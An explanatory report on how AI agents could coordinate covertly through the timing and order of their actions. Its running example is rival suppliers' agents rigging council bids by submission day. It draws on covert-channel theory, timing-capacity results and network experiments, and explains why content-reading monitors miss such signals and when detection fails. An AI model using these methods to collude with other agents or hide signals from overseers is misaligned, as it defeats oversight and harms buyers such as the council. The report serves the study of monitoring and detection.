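# Covert coordination among AI agents through the timing and ordering of actions

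## What is coordination through timing and order?

Agents coordinate through timing and order when they convey information by when they act, or in what sequence, without writing anything to one another. Everything they write or submit looks ordinary. Suppose two rival suppliers, A and B, each use an AI agent to bid for a town council's road-repair contracts. Bidding on a contract opens on Monday morning and closes on Friday afternoon. Until it closes, the council's online portal hides the prices but shows when each bid arrived. Agent A bids on Monday if its supplier wants the contract and on Friday if its supplier does not much care. Agent B treats a Monday bid from A as a claim on the contract and enters a price high enough to lose. On other contracts the two swap roles. The council pays more than it would if the suppliers competed, yet every bid is complete, properly signed and inside the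 deadline.

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task through a series of actions it chooses itself. In *The Future of Agentic AI*, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four British regulators, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of users, plans its own work and may deal with other agents. The person or organisation for whom an agent acts is its principal, here one of the two suppliers. Agents of quite different designs tend to work in the same loop. The agent observes something, reasons about it together with the information it already holds privately, and acts, and the result feeds into the next round. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found this loop in all four agents they analysed in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*.

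Agents act through tool calls, which are requests to outside software to open a page, read a file or submit a bid. Each call has content, such as the price in a bid, as well as a time and a place in a sequence. An action log records which agent did what, and when. A content-based monitor is a person or program that judges what agents write or submit, such as a procurement officer who checks each bid for errors and suspicious wording. The officer has no reason to open the bidding portal's list of arrival times, even if it is in the same folder as the bids.

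### Signals, leaders and common causes

Suppose that whenever A bids on Monday, B bids high on Friday. This pattern fits coordination, in which A sends a signal and B interprets it by a convention, a shared understanding of what an early bid means. It also fits two innocent explanations equally well.

In one of them, A is only a leader. Its supplier has a depot in the north of the town, so A gets its cost estimates for northern roads first and bids as soon as it has them. B has seen that A usually wins in the north and puts its effort elsewhere. B learns something from A's timing, but A would bid on Monday even if no one were watching. In the other story, neither agent watches the other. The council publishes a road survey on Monday, which lets A price the northern contracts at once and shows B that they would be expensive for it. The survey is a common cause, an outside event that produces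 a matching pattern without any signal passing between the agents. A shared design, such as the same model under both agents, could also be a common cause.

The three cases look the same in an ordinary log because the agents would act differently only if conditions changed. If the portal stopped showing arrival times, B would bid as before in the survey case but differently in the other two. If A knew the times were hidden, it would gain nothing by bidding on Monday if it had been signalling, but it would still bid then if it had early cost estimates.

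This difficulty is an old one in competition law. Firms that merely behave alike, without an agreement or concerted practice, do not break the law, as the law firm Linklaters points out in *Agentic AI*, but enforcers have always found it hard to distinguish such conduct from illegal price signalling. AI makes intent even harder to judge. In *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considers it possible that advanced systems told to maximise profits will learn to reach coordinated outcomes even though no human meant them to collude. The CMA also notes that it may be able to remedy harmful coordination through a market investigation without first establishing that the businesses had reached a tacit or explicit understanding. A regulator with that power could act for the council before anyone knew which of the three stories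 was true.

### The confined program and the prisoners

The idea that a program might communicate through its behaviour alone predates AI agents by half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on private data. The customer can stop the service from touching other files, but may not be able to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed ways a service might leak the data. It could store the data until its owner next called it, write them to a file, send them in a message, or encode them in the bill for its work.

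Lampson's last example needs none of these. The service varies how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, which speeds up or slows down the shared machine a little, and another program running at the same time observes the difference. Other users also affect the machine, so the channel is noisy. Lampson observed that suitable coding would still get the information through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service had any effect on the system.

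Lampson used the word "covert" only for channels "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine, and put files and bills in separate categories. Later usage is broader, and Millen recalls in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* how leaks through stored data came to be called covert channels too. From here on, a covert channel means a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. For example, the council's portal displays arrival times so that everyone can see that the deadline was kept, but Agent A uses them to pass other information.

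About a decade after Lampson, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed a related puzzle about two accomplices who are held in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but only through couriers who work for the warden, who reads every letter. He allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged letter. The prisoners accept his terms because they cannot coordinate without letters. They therefore need letters that carry the plan but look innocent however closely the warden reads them.

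*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traces the puzzle to schemes for verifying a ban on nuclear tests, in which a host would pass on encrypted messages after checking that they contained only the agreed content. In the paper's simplest example, the sender hides a single bit. Every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host decrypts whichever form arrives and finds the expected text. A receiver who knows about the two forms reads the same text and also notes which form was sent. Agent A can hide a bit in the same way by choosing whether to submit a bid on Monday or on Friday, with the same price and wording.

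Lampson's service is not allowed to communicate with its owner during the run, whereas the prisoners may write to each other as much as they like, provided their messages are inspected. Millen would reserve "covert channel" for Lampson's case and call the prisoners' trick information hiding. The bidding agents are more like Lampson's service, because the portal gives them no way to write to each other. Agents that post on a shared message board, as some did in 2026, are more like the prisoners.

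### Side channels, storage and clocks

Unlike a covert channel, a side channel has no sender. It is an unintended leak, through timing or other behaviour, from a system that is only doing its work. The agent with the northern depot is the source of a side channel, because its early bids reveal where its supplier's costs are low. Liang and colleagues showed that such leaks are substantial in current agents, where the choice, order and timing of ordinary web requests reveal private information about the user. They call these leaks "behavioral covert channels", but the agents in their study were not trying to inform anyone, so in the terms used here they are side channels. If agent A's choice of day comes to depend on how B reacts to it, A becomes a sender and the side channel becomes a covert channel.

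Engineers also classify covert channels by how they carry information. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives the standard definitions. In a storage channel, one program changes something the system stores and another program reads it. Millen found his first example just after he had proved that a secure operating system satisfied its formal security model. A program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a program without access could detect this. In a timing channel, the sender varies its use of a shared resource to change how long the receiver waits. Two programs that take turns on one processor can do this. At each prearranged moment, the sender either runs or stays idle, and the receiver can tell which because it cannot run while the sender does.

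Gligor adds that the two kinds are not fundamentally different in theory, and that a designer can turn one into the other by replacing a clock with a stored variable. In the portal example, a bid's arrival time is a matter of timing, but it is also a stored value that agent B can look up on Thursday. The council cares about which feature of the bid A varies, and here that is the time. This report therefore uses "timing channel" for any covert channel in which the moment of an action, or the gap between actions, carries the information.

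In an ordering channel, the sequence of actions carries the message. With two contracts open at once, agent A could submit both bids within the same minute, starting with the one its supplier wants. Agent B can then read the message from the order of the bids without knowing when each was submitted. *Covert Channels*, a set of UC Davis course slides, gives an example from computing in which two programs share a disk whose arm serves requests in the direction it is already travelling. The receiver reads a block at position 150, which leaves the arm there. The sender then reads a block at either 140 or 162. When the receiver next requests positions 139 and 161 together, the disk delivers 139 first if the arm had moved down and 161 first if it had moved up, so the order of the replies carries the message. By the usual definition this is a storage channel, since nobody measures time. But a receiver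 could get the same bit by timing each reply, which is why the slides define timing channels by a "temporal or ordering relationship" and include both.

Designers of systems for AI agents have adopted the older catalogue of covert channels. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system that blocks the obvious routes between agents, and lists the channels that remain: the intervals between an agent's requests, whether it makes a request at all, the length of its outputs, and its choice among legitimate phrasings or orderings. The list does not include every hidden channel. In the controlled markets of *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), language-model bidders secretly coordinated their bids by passing internal model states directly to each other, while the public record looked ordinary. That is evidence that a clean transcript can accompany coordinated bidding, but not that agents can coordinate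 through timing alone.

### How much one bid reveals

How much agent B learns from a Monday bid is a question with a numerical answer, and the method comes from Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in 1948. Shannon measured information by the uncertainty it removes. The unit is the bit, the amount in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

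H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

If supplier A wants half of all contracts, B's uncertainty (entropy) about whether A wants a given contract is 1 bit. If A wants only one in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because B could always guess that A does not want the contract and be right nine times out of ten. A signal cannot remove more uncertainty than B had, so even a perfect one would carry only 0.47 bits per contract.

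Mutual information is the number of bits that observing one quantity reveals about another. Write X for whether A's supplier wants the contract and Y for the day of the bid. Then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that B still has, on average, after seeing the day. Let early and late bids be equally likely. If the signal is always right, no uncertainty remains and each bid carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose that the agent's timing is right only 75% of the time, perhaps because cost data sometimes come in late. After a Monday bid the odds that A wants the contract are three to one, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25), or about 0.81 bits. The bid has carried about 0.19.

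That is much less than the three quarters of a bit one might expect. Shannon explained why using a channel so noisy that its output is unrelated to its input. Half the symbols still come out right by chance, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin, so accuracy has to be measured against that baseline. The receiver also does not know which symbols are wrong, which reduces the information received even on a good channel. In Shannon's example, 99% accuracy yields 0.919 bits per symbol rather than 0.99.

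| How often the day of the bid matches A's interest | Bits per bid |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

A signal that was always wrong would also carry a full bit, because B could take it to mean the opposite. These amounts are for one bid. A channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, also depends on how often the agents act.

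Mutual information does not identify causes. It is symmetric in the two quantities, so it does not even indicate a direction. An agent that bids early because its estimates are ready may reveal 0.19 bits per contract about its supplier's interest, just as a signalling agent would. A road survey that influences both agents will create mutual information between A's timing and B's prices even if nothing passes between them.

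Entropy alone is an even poorer guide, as an experiment that used numbers instead of timing shows. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents play simple games of cooperation. Some pairs were told to communicate, but only through sequences of ten numbers with no agreed meaning. Others produced ten numbers for no stated purpose, or received them from an outside random generator. One of the games was Snowdrift, in which each player does best to do the opposite of the other. Entropy was measured on a scale where 1 means that every number is equally common. In one-round games of Snowdrift using decimal numbers, it was 0.98 when the generator made the numbers, 0.96 when agents produced them without a purpose and 0.54 when agents were trying to communicate. Trying to communicate thus made the numbers much less evenly distributed, but it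 made no discernible difference to how often the agents cooperated in that game. Low entropy can also occur without any message. An agent that always sends the same ten numbers has an entropy of zero and conveys nothing. Similarly, a supplier's agent that bids every Monday, whatever its supplier wants, leaves a very regular log but tells its rival nothing.

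## How much can the timing and order of actions say?

A bid that arrives on either Monday or Friday gives agent B at most one bit, because agent A has only two days to choose from. Finer timing or more bids give A more options. If m options are equally likely and B can always tell them apart, A's choice carries log₂ m bits. A can vary whether it acts, when it acts, the gaps between its actions or their order, and each method has its own drawbacks and its own kind of noise.

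### Silence, slots, gaps and order

In the simplest scheme, the agents divide time into intervals, and in each interval A either acts or stays silent. If A does each half the time, every interval carries one bit, including the silent ones. An agent that acts less often conveys less per interval but more per action. If it acts in one interval out of ten, it conveys at most 0.47 bits per interval, or 4.7 bits per action. Silence leaves no entry in the action log, so B has to know when each interval began and ended, and that A could have acted in it but chose not to.

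A can instead act exactly once and convey information by its choice of time slot. An hour has 60 one-minute slots, so one action carries log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. Dividing the hour into 3,600 one-second slots only doubles this to 11.8 bits, since every extra bit needs twice as many slots. Noise reduces the number of slots A can use. If a bid may land up to two minutes before or after the minute A intended, A has to space the possible slots five minutes apart so that B never confuses two signals. That leaves 12 slots, which carry 3.6 bits.

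Slots require a common clock, because B must know when the hour began. B can measure the gap between two actions without one, because subtracting one timestamp from the next cancels any constant clock error. If A uses m different gaps equally often, each gap carries log₂ m bits, and the rate is log₂ m divided by the average gap. *TCP/IP Timing Channels* (Sellke, Wang and colleagues, 2009) compares two codes for sending data between computers. With four gaps, from 60 to 120 milliseconds in steps of 20, each gap carries 2 bits and lasts 90 milliseconds on average, giving 22 bits per second. With sixteen gaps in the same steps, each carries 4 bits, but the average rises to 210 milliseconds and the rate falls to 19 bits per second. A sender does better by using short gaps more often than long ones. For a shortest gap of 50 milliseconds and steps of 10, Sellke and colleagues calculate that such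 a code can reach about 41 bits per second.

The fourth carrier is order. A can arrange n distinct actions in n! orders, so its choice of order can carry log₂ n! bits. Five actions have 120 possible orders and can carry 6.9 bits, while ten have 3,628,800 and can carry 21.8 bits. If the council opened ten road contracts at once, the order of A's ten bids could give B the supplier's complete ranking of the contracts, whereas a yes or no on each would take only ten bits.

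These figures assume that every order is possible and that the actions are distinguishable. If an agent has to open a form before it can submit it, half of the 120 orders of five actions are impossible, and a choice among the remaining 60 carries 5.9 bits, as much as the choice of a minute in an hour. Ten requests for the same page look the same in any order, so their order carries no information.

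Order survives any delay that affects all the actions equally, but uneven delays can swap neighbours. *Steganographic Communication in Ordered Channels* (Chakinala and colleagues, 2006) models this noise as a jammer who rearranges packets in transit. With two actions, a swap one time in ten reduces the single bit to 0.53, the same as for a bid whose day is right 90% of the time. With ten actions, suppose the sequence arrives either intact or with one of its nine neighbouring pairs swapped, and that all ten outcomes are equally likely. B's uncertainty about which outcome happened removes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, leaving 18.5 of the original 21.8.

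### Rings that arrive after a random delay

Real delays can be of any length, not just whole minutes or whole places in a sequence. In *Bits through queues*, Anantharam and Verdú (1996) worked out how much information timing can carry when every signal takes a random time to arrive. Their main model is a queue with one server, such as a router that forwards packets one at a time, where the receiver sees only the times at which packets leave. They also analysed a simpler case, the telephone signalling channel.

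In this model, the sender rings the receiver's telephone and nobody picks up. Each ring reaches the receiver after a random delay S, and the sender learns at once that it has arrived. The sender then waits for a time W, which it chooses to suit its message, before it rings again. The receiver therefore observes gaps of length W + S and has to infer W without knowing S. Long waits make the random delay relatively small, so each ring is more informative, but they also mean fewer rings. The capacity is the best achievable compromise:

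C = max I(W; W + S) / (E[W] + E[S]),

where E denotes an average and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the waiting times. The top of the fraction is the information in one ring, and the bottom is the average time that one ring takes.

For one family of delays the formula has a simple solution. A delay is exponentially distributed if a ring that has not yet arrived is always equally likely to arrive in the next second, however long it has been on its way. In that case

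C = 1 / (e × E[S]) nats per second,

where e is about 2.718 and a nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits. With a mean delay of 2 seconds, the capacity is 0.184 nats or about 0.27 bits per second, which makes 16 bits a minute. Put another way, the sender can convey 0.53 bits per mean delay. If rings take a tenth of a second on average, that is 5.3 bits per second, and if they take an hour, it is about half a bit per hour.

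The number e comes from the trade-off in waiting times. With exponential delays, a sender that chooses its waits optimally and produces an average gap of m seconds conveys ln(m/E[S]) nats with each ring, where E[S] is the mean delay. Dividing by m gives the rate, which is highest when m is e times the mean delay. *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival* states the same optimum for queues, where packets should arrive at 1/e of the rate the server can handle. The following figures are for a mean delay of 2 seconds.

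| Average gap between rings (seconds) | Bits per ring | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 5.4 | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 3.32 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 4.91 | 0.08 |

A sender that rings only every ten seconds loses little, and one that rings once a minute still conveys nearly five bits per ring. Agents that act rarely can therefore convey information through timing, as long as their delays are short compared with the gaps between their actions.

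Anantharam and Verdú also proved that no queue with independent delays of the same mean has a lower capacity than the exponential one. In a 1994 conference paper of the same name, they compared the exponential queue's role to that of Gaussian noise, the standard model of random interference on an ordinary channel. A delay that never varies, however long, leaves the gaps unchanged because every ring arrives equally late. Sellke and colleagues point out that with such a delay and perfectly precise clocks, the capacity is infinite. Khanna and Sudan, in *Delays and the Capacity of Continuous-time Channels*, trace this possibility to the infinite number of instants at which a sender could act. An actual log removes it by rounding times. If the council's portal records whole seconds, a bid has only 3,600 possible arrival times in an hour, however precisely the agent times it.

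Timing can also add to the information that the content carries. The 1994 paper describes a queue whose packets each contain a single bit. The queue can convey more bits per second than the number of packets its server handles per second, because the times at which packets leave also carry information. An auditor who counts only the bits in the packets therefore gets a total that is too low.

### Control by timing alone

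A rate in bits does not show whether a receiver could do anything useful with the signal. *Stabilizing a linear system using phone calls when time is information* (Khojasteh, Franceschetti and Ranade, 2018) answers that question for the demanding task of stabilizing an unstable system. The controller cannot observe the system it has to stabilize. A sensor can, but its only way to help is to ring the controller's telephone, and the rings have no content.

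Write X for how far the system is from where it should be and U for the controller's push. The system obeys

dX/dt = aX + bU,

with a greater than zero, so a deviation that nobody corrects grows in proportion to its size and doubles every (ln 2)/a seconds. The controller's uncertainty doubles with it. To know the deviation as precisely as before, the controller needs one more bit for every doubling, or a nats per second. This is the system's entropy rate, the rate at which it generates uncertainty.

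Khojasteh and colleagues proved that the deviation can shrink to zero only if the timing capacity is at least as large as the entropy rate, C ≥ a. This holds whatever code the sensor uses and however the controller turns rings into pushes. To succeed, the controller must in effect know where the system would have gone without its help, so it must know the starting position ever more exactly. An error in that position grows by a factor of e^(a·t) over t seconds, so the controller needs about a·t nats of information by then to keep up. The rings that have arrived by then can supply at most about C·t nats.

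They also showed that, with exponential delays, any capacity above the entropy rate is sufficient. The sensor encodes the starting position as an endless sequence of waiting times. As rings come in, the controller finds the starting position that best fits all the gaps so far, calculates where the system must be now and pushes it towards zero. Its estimate gets more precise faster than the errors grow. The controller needs only the starting position because nothing else disturbs the system. With random disturbances, the sensor would have to keep reporting new events, and the proof would not apply.

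The two conditions and the formula for exponential delays imply that the mean delay must be shorter than 1/(ea) seconds. If the deviation doubles every ten seconds, the rings must take less than about 5.3 seconds on average. With the earlier 2-second delay, rings can stabilise a system whose deviation takes more than 3.8 seconds to double.

In a simulation, Khojasteh and colleagues let a deviation grow by 20% at every step and ran 500 trials at each of a range of capacities. A trial succeeded if the deviation was at most 0.05 after 250 steps. The share of successes rose abruptly around the predicted capacity, 0.26 bits per step. The simulation drew the controller's decoding errors from an assumed formula instead of decoding actual gaps, so it illustrates the threshold but does not demonstrate a practical code.

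Longer delays usually vary more, which blurs the gaps, and they make the information out of date. The second effect is clearest in an earlier paper, Khojasteh, Tallapragada and colleagues (2016), *The value of timing information in event-triggered control*. In its setup, a sensor sends a message whenever the error in the controller's estimate reaches a threshold known to both. If the message arrives instantly, its timing reveals the size of the error, so the message needs only one bit, for whether the estimate is too high or too low. If the message takes an unknown time, the controller doesn't know when the error reached the threshold, and the error has kept growing in the meantime.

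If the longest possible delay is below a critical value, timing supplies so much of the information that the messages can carry data at an arbitrarily low rate. Above that value, the required data rate starts to rise. For a system with one variable, the critical value is the time in which the deviation doubles, which is ten seconds in the example above. The figure for bare rings, 5.3 seconds, differs because it limits the average delay rather than the longest, and because bare rings carry no data.

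How long a signal stays useful therefore depends on how quickly its subject changes. A supplier's interest in a road contract hardly changes between Monday and Friday, so agent B loses nothing by reading the arrival times on Thursday. Two trading agents that react to a price from one second to the next have to read each other's signals almost immediately.

### Rates measured on computer networks

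*IP Covert Timing Channels* (Cabuk, Brodley and Shields, 2004) measured how well timing can carry a message over the internet. The sender divided time into equal intervals, sending a packet in the middle of an interval for a 1 and nothing for a 0. The channel ran between Purdue and Georgetown universities, where a round trip normally took 31.5 milliseconds. With 60-millisecond intervals, it carried 16.67 bits per second, and nearly 98% of the characters arrived correctly. Each character took eight intervals, and marking the start of each block took additional time, so the text arrived at about 1.85 characters per second.

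Shorter intervals made the channel faster but less accurate, and network traffic also reduced accuracy. With intervals of 0.08 seconds, every character arrived correctly under normal conditions, but accuracy fell to 82% when the network was congested and the average round trip rose to 42 milliseconds. Packets went missing or arrived in a neighbouring interval, and busy computers or drifting clocks could have the same effect. The worst errors came from lost synchronisation. A lasting change in the delay shifted all the following packets by an interval, so the receiver misread everything until the next starting packet. The receiver could not acknowledge a character or ask the sender to slow down.

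Sellke and colleagues avoided most of the synchronisation problem by putting the information in the gaps between packets. Their code turned each character into three gaps, and the receiver decoded each character separately, so one late packet did not spoil the rest of the text. They sent a 1,336-character text from Purdue to computers at Princeton, Stanford, Zurich, Madrid and Beijing every day for ten days, at ten settings. The rates ranged from 37 to 124 bits per second, and the average character error rate ranged from 0.8% to 12.2%, depending on the destination and the setting. For Princeton, the error rate was 0.8% at 43 bits per second and 6.2% at 124 bits per second.

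The results also confirm that variation in the delay matters more than its length. The round trip to Beijing took 273 milliseconds, almost seven times as long as the one to Princeton. Yet when the code's gaps were 5 milliseconds apart, the receiver in Beijing made fewer errors than the one in Princeton at every setting. With gaps 10 milliseconds apart, the Princeton receiver was clearly better.

On one day, the error rate for transmissions to Princeton jumped to 14%. Sellke and colleagues found that about 4% of the gaps had changed by 3 milliseconds, just over the 2.5 that the code could tolerate, and a single wrong gap could ruin a character. A timing code that has worked well for days can therefore fail when some gaps change by half a millisecond more than it can tolerate. During busy afternoons, gaps were anywhere from 50 milliseconds too short to 120 too long, and the error rate was between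 6% and 7%.

Packet order has a different kind of noise, because the internet often delivers packets out of order. Software restores the sequence before applications see it. *A Novel Class of Robust Covert Channels Using Out-of-Order Packets* (El-Atawy, Duan and Al-Shaer, 2017) used this reordering as a carrier. It restricted the sender to selected permutations, which makes the signal more reliable but reduces the number of possible messages. For example, a sender could use only the orders that take an even number of swaps to produce from the standard order. Any single swap in transit would then produce an order that takes an odd number, which the receiver would recognise as an error. This reduces the capacity by exactly one bit, because half the orders are no longer available. For four packets, the maximum falls from 4.6 bits to 3.6.

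None of these rates is a capacity in Shannon's sense. Cabuk and colleagues signalled at 16.67 bits per second without error correction, so the receiver reliably learned somewhat less than that. The experiments also used programs that did nothing else and could time packets to within milliseconds. Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) proved in *Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* that the number of packets a sender can add to random traffic without being noticed grows only with the square root of that traffic.

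### From packets to agents

The theory and the network experiments rest on conditions that AI agents often do not meet. The capacity theorem assumes that sender and receiver both know how the delays are distributed. An agent's delay includes the time its model spends reasoning and the time its tools take to respond, and both can change between tasks. *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2000) showed that the receiver can decode with less knowledge, by choosing the message that would explain the observed times with the smallest total delay. With a suitable code, this rule achieves 1/(e × mean delay) nats per second for any delays whose statistics stay the same over time.

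The sender is in a harder position. Sundaresan and Verdú assume that it knows the distribution of the delays when it chooses a code, and they caution that their result does not imply that one code would work for every distribution. They also assume that the delay statistics are stable, which is false for an agent whose delays drift during the day. They calculated the effect of a server deliberately adding delay without knowing the code. The formula uses the sum of the two mean delays, so adding a mean of 2 seconds to the original 2 would halve the guaranteed rate, from 0.27 to 0.13 bits per second.

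Acknowledgements are often missing as well. The telephone sender knows when each ring has arrived, but agent A does not find out when, or whether, B looks at the portal. Sometimes this makes no difference, since Anantharam and Verdú proved that feedback cannot raise the capacity of a queue with exponential delays. *Feedback Increases the Capacity of Queues with Bounded Service Times* (2023) shows that it can help when delays have an upper limit. Even then, feedback adds nothing if the server always takes the newest packet first, according to *Bits Through Queues With Feedback* (2017).

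Acknowledgements matter less for agents that share a log than for telephones. Once the portal has stored the time of A's bid, B can read it at any time, and the bid cannot get lost or stuck in a queue. The remaining noise is the difference between when A meant to act and when the portal recorded the bid. Its size depends on how accurately an agent can time its own actions, and only experiments with agents can measure that.

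Senders also need long messages to approach a channel's capacity. To decode them, Sundaresan and Verdú's receiver has to compare the observed times with every possible message, and the number of possible messages grows exponentially with the length of the transmission. Two agents that meet over twenty road contracts a year cannot use such codes. They would need signals that are hard to misread even once, such as acting on a Monday or a Friday, and their rate would be a tiny fraction of what the portal's clock allows. That may still be enough, because one bit settles which supplier takes a contract, so twenty bits a year would divide up the council's entire road programme.

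All the senders and receivers in these studies also shared a code before they started. Cabuk and colleagues fixed the length of the interval and the starting signal in advance, Sellke's two computers held the same code book, and the controller knew how the sensor turned positions into waiting times. Rival suppliers' agents start without a shared code, so B could see every arrival time to the second and still not know what A meant.

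## Why does a monitor that reads content miss it?

A content-based monitor misses a timing signal because the signal is not in anything it reads. The council's procurement officer checks prices and wording, which can be the same whether agent A bids on Monday or on Friday. Language models now often do this kind of checking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the common practice of having a model review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. Using a more capable model does not help if the signal is not in the material it reviews.

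### The zero-information argument

Let X again be whether A's supplier wants a contract, and let T be the full text of A's bid, including the price. Suppose that A writes all its bids in the same way, so that any given text is as likely for a contract the supplier wants as for one it does not:

P(T | X = yes) = P(T | X = no).

Reading T then does not change the odds on X. The uncertainty H(X|T) equals H(X), and the mutual information I(X;T) is zero. The monitor's verdict depends only on T and perhaps its own randomness, so each verdict is also equally likely in both cases. The monitor therefore guesses correctly no more often than someone who has not read the bids.

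The arrival time Y changes this. The information in text and time together is

I(X; T, Y) = I(X; T) + I(X; Y | T).

The first term is still zero. If A's timing is a perfect signal and the supplier wants half of the contracts, the second term is 1 bit, so the arrival times carry all the information about which contracts the supplier wants.

The officer probably cares more about whether A is signalling at all than about what A's supplier wants, but the same argument applies. If A would write the same bids with or without an arrangement with B, the officer cannot detect the arrangement by reading the bids.

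Small habits can break the assumption that the text stays the same. A might mention its supplier's nearby depot in 60% of its bids for contracts the supplier wants and in 40% of the others. A reader who noticed could guess whether the supplier wants a contract and be right 60% of the time, which would provide 0.03 bits of information per bid. Prices reveal much more, since A has to bid low to win. But an honest supplier also bids low for work it wants, so A's prices show its interest without showing that it told anyone.

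B's prices are more useful to the officer, because coordination can leave traces in the content even when the signal itself does not. B bids higher than it would under competition, and an officer with a good estimate of the competitive price could notice that without timing data. High costs can also raise a price, so a high bid is only a reason to investigate further.

### What the full log adds

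A monitor that reads arrival times can still miss the coordination if it judges each bid on its own. Suppose A bids on Monday for half of all contracts and on Friday for the rest, while B bids high on half and low on the rest. Neither habit is unusual, so a monitor that compares each bid only with its bidder's normal habits finds nothing wrong, however many contracts it checks. Comparing the two bidders' records would show that B bid high every time A bid on Monday and low every time A bid on Friday. If the two were unrelated, the chance of ten such matches in a row would be 1 in 1,024.

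The monitor needs both records to make that comparison. Supplier A's compliance team can see when its own agent bids, and supplier B's team can see its own agent's prices, but neither sees the other's internal records, so even a company that logs everything its agents do has only half of the pattern. The council has both halves once bidding closes, as would a regulator that asked for them.

Somebody who examines the actions, contents and times of all the agents together avoids all these failures. The matches could still be either signalling or innocent, because the northern depot or the council's road survey could also produce ten in a row.

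### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

To judge a full log, a monitor has to compare it with cover behaviour, the pattern of actions the agents would show if they were not coordinating. It then decides whether the log is cover behaviour or contains a signal, and it can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real signal. If it never raises an alarm, its false-alarm rate is 0 and its miss rate is 1. If it tosses a coin, both rates are one half. In both cases the rates add up to 1, as they do for any monitor that gets no information from the log, whereas for a perfect monitor they add up to 0.

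How close a monitor can get to 0 depends on how much the two patterns differ. Cachin (2000) proposed a measure of this in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, steganography being the art of hiding a message inside an innocent one. Write P_C(x) for the probability of observing x under cover behaviour and P_S(x) for its probability when there is a hidden message. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy

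D = Σ P_C(x) ln (P_C(x) / P_S(x)),

where the sum runs over everything the monitor might observe. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and then nobody who merely watches can do better than guess. Otherwise it limits the monitor through the inequality

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2).

Suppose an honest A would bid on Monday half the time, and signalling raises this to 60%. For one bid, D is 0.020 and the two error rates add up to at least 0.90. If the bids are independent, D grows in proportion to their number. After 20 bids, D is 0.41 and the error rates add up to at least 0.55. After 100 bids, D is 2.04 and the inequality no longer rules out an error-free test. The best test is then to raise the alarm if 56 or more of the 100 bids arrived on a Monday, which gives 14% false alarms and 18% misses.

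A small difference per action is therefore safe only for an agent that acts rarely. Song, Kong and You made this criticism of Cachin's definition in *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence* (K-L divergence is also called relative entropy). They argued that security also depends greatly on the sample size and the number of different values an observation can take.

A signal doesn't always leave such a difference. Suppose A's supplier wants half of the contracts, in no particular pattern, and an honest A would have bid on a random half of them on Monday anyway. The signalling agent's days then look exactly like the honest agent's, so D is zero however long the monitor watches, even though every bid gives B a full bit. The council can still compare more things at once, such as A's days together with B's prices, which may reveal a signal that A's days alone do not.

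### Adding actions and delaying them

Soltani and colleagues' work on packet traffic centers on the difference between a signal that changes the overall pattern and one that leaves it intact. In their model, a warden watches packets travel from one computer to another. The packets follow a Poisson process, meaning they arrive at random at a steady average rate of λ per second, regardless of earlier arrivals. Over T seconds, the warden expects λT packets.

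In the first version, the warden sees only when packets pass, not who sent them. A hidden sender adds some of its own at random times. The combined traffic is also a Poisson process, with a slightly higher rate, so once the warden has counted the packets, it learns nothing more from the gaps between them. With 10,000 expected packets, the count normally varies by about 100 (√10,000) in either direction. A sender that adds 14 packets on average stays well within this range, and the warden's error rates still add up to at least 0.9.

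A warden who expects 10,000 ordinary packets can usually catch a sender that adds 1,000 more. If the warden raises the alarm at more than 10,500 packets, the chance of a false alarm is at most 4% and the chance of missing the sender is at most 4.4%. Counting is enough to catch any sender that adds many more than √(λT) packets, where λT is the expected number of ordinary packets, however the sender times them. If traffic grows a hundredfold, the sender can add only ten times as many packets, so their share of the traffic falls to a tenth of what it was.

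In the second version, the warden checks the contents and recognises any packet that does not belong. The sender can no longer add packets, but it can hold back existing ones and release them later. It shares a secret code book with the receiver, and every sequence of gaps between packets in the book follows the same statistics as ordinary traffic, so a warden without the book can't tell the two apart. The number of hidden bits can then grow in proportion to the amount of traffic, λT. Delaying packets avoids the higher rate that added packets cause, which becomes more obvious the longer the warden counts. However, the sender must first slow the stream to collect a small stock of packets, and the warden will notice if the stock is much larger than √(λT).

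Soltani and colleagues assume that the sender and the warden both know λ, and that the warden knows the whole method except the secret code book. For the delay code, they also assume that the receiver sees the packets through a queue that has exponentially distributed service times and can handle packets faster than they arrive. The proportional growth applies to long streams of traffic, so it is not guaranteed for twenty bids a year.

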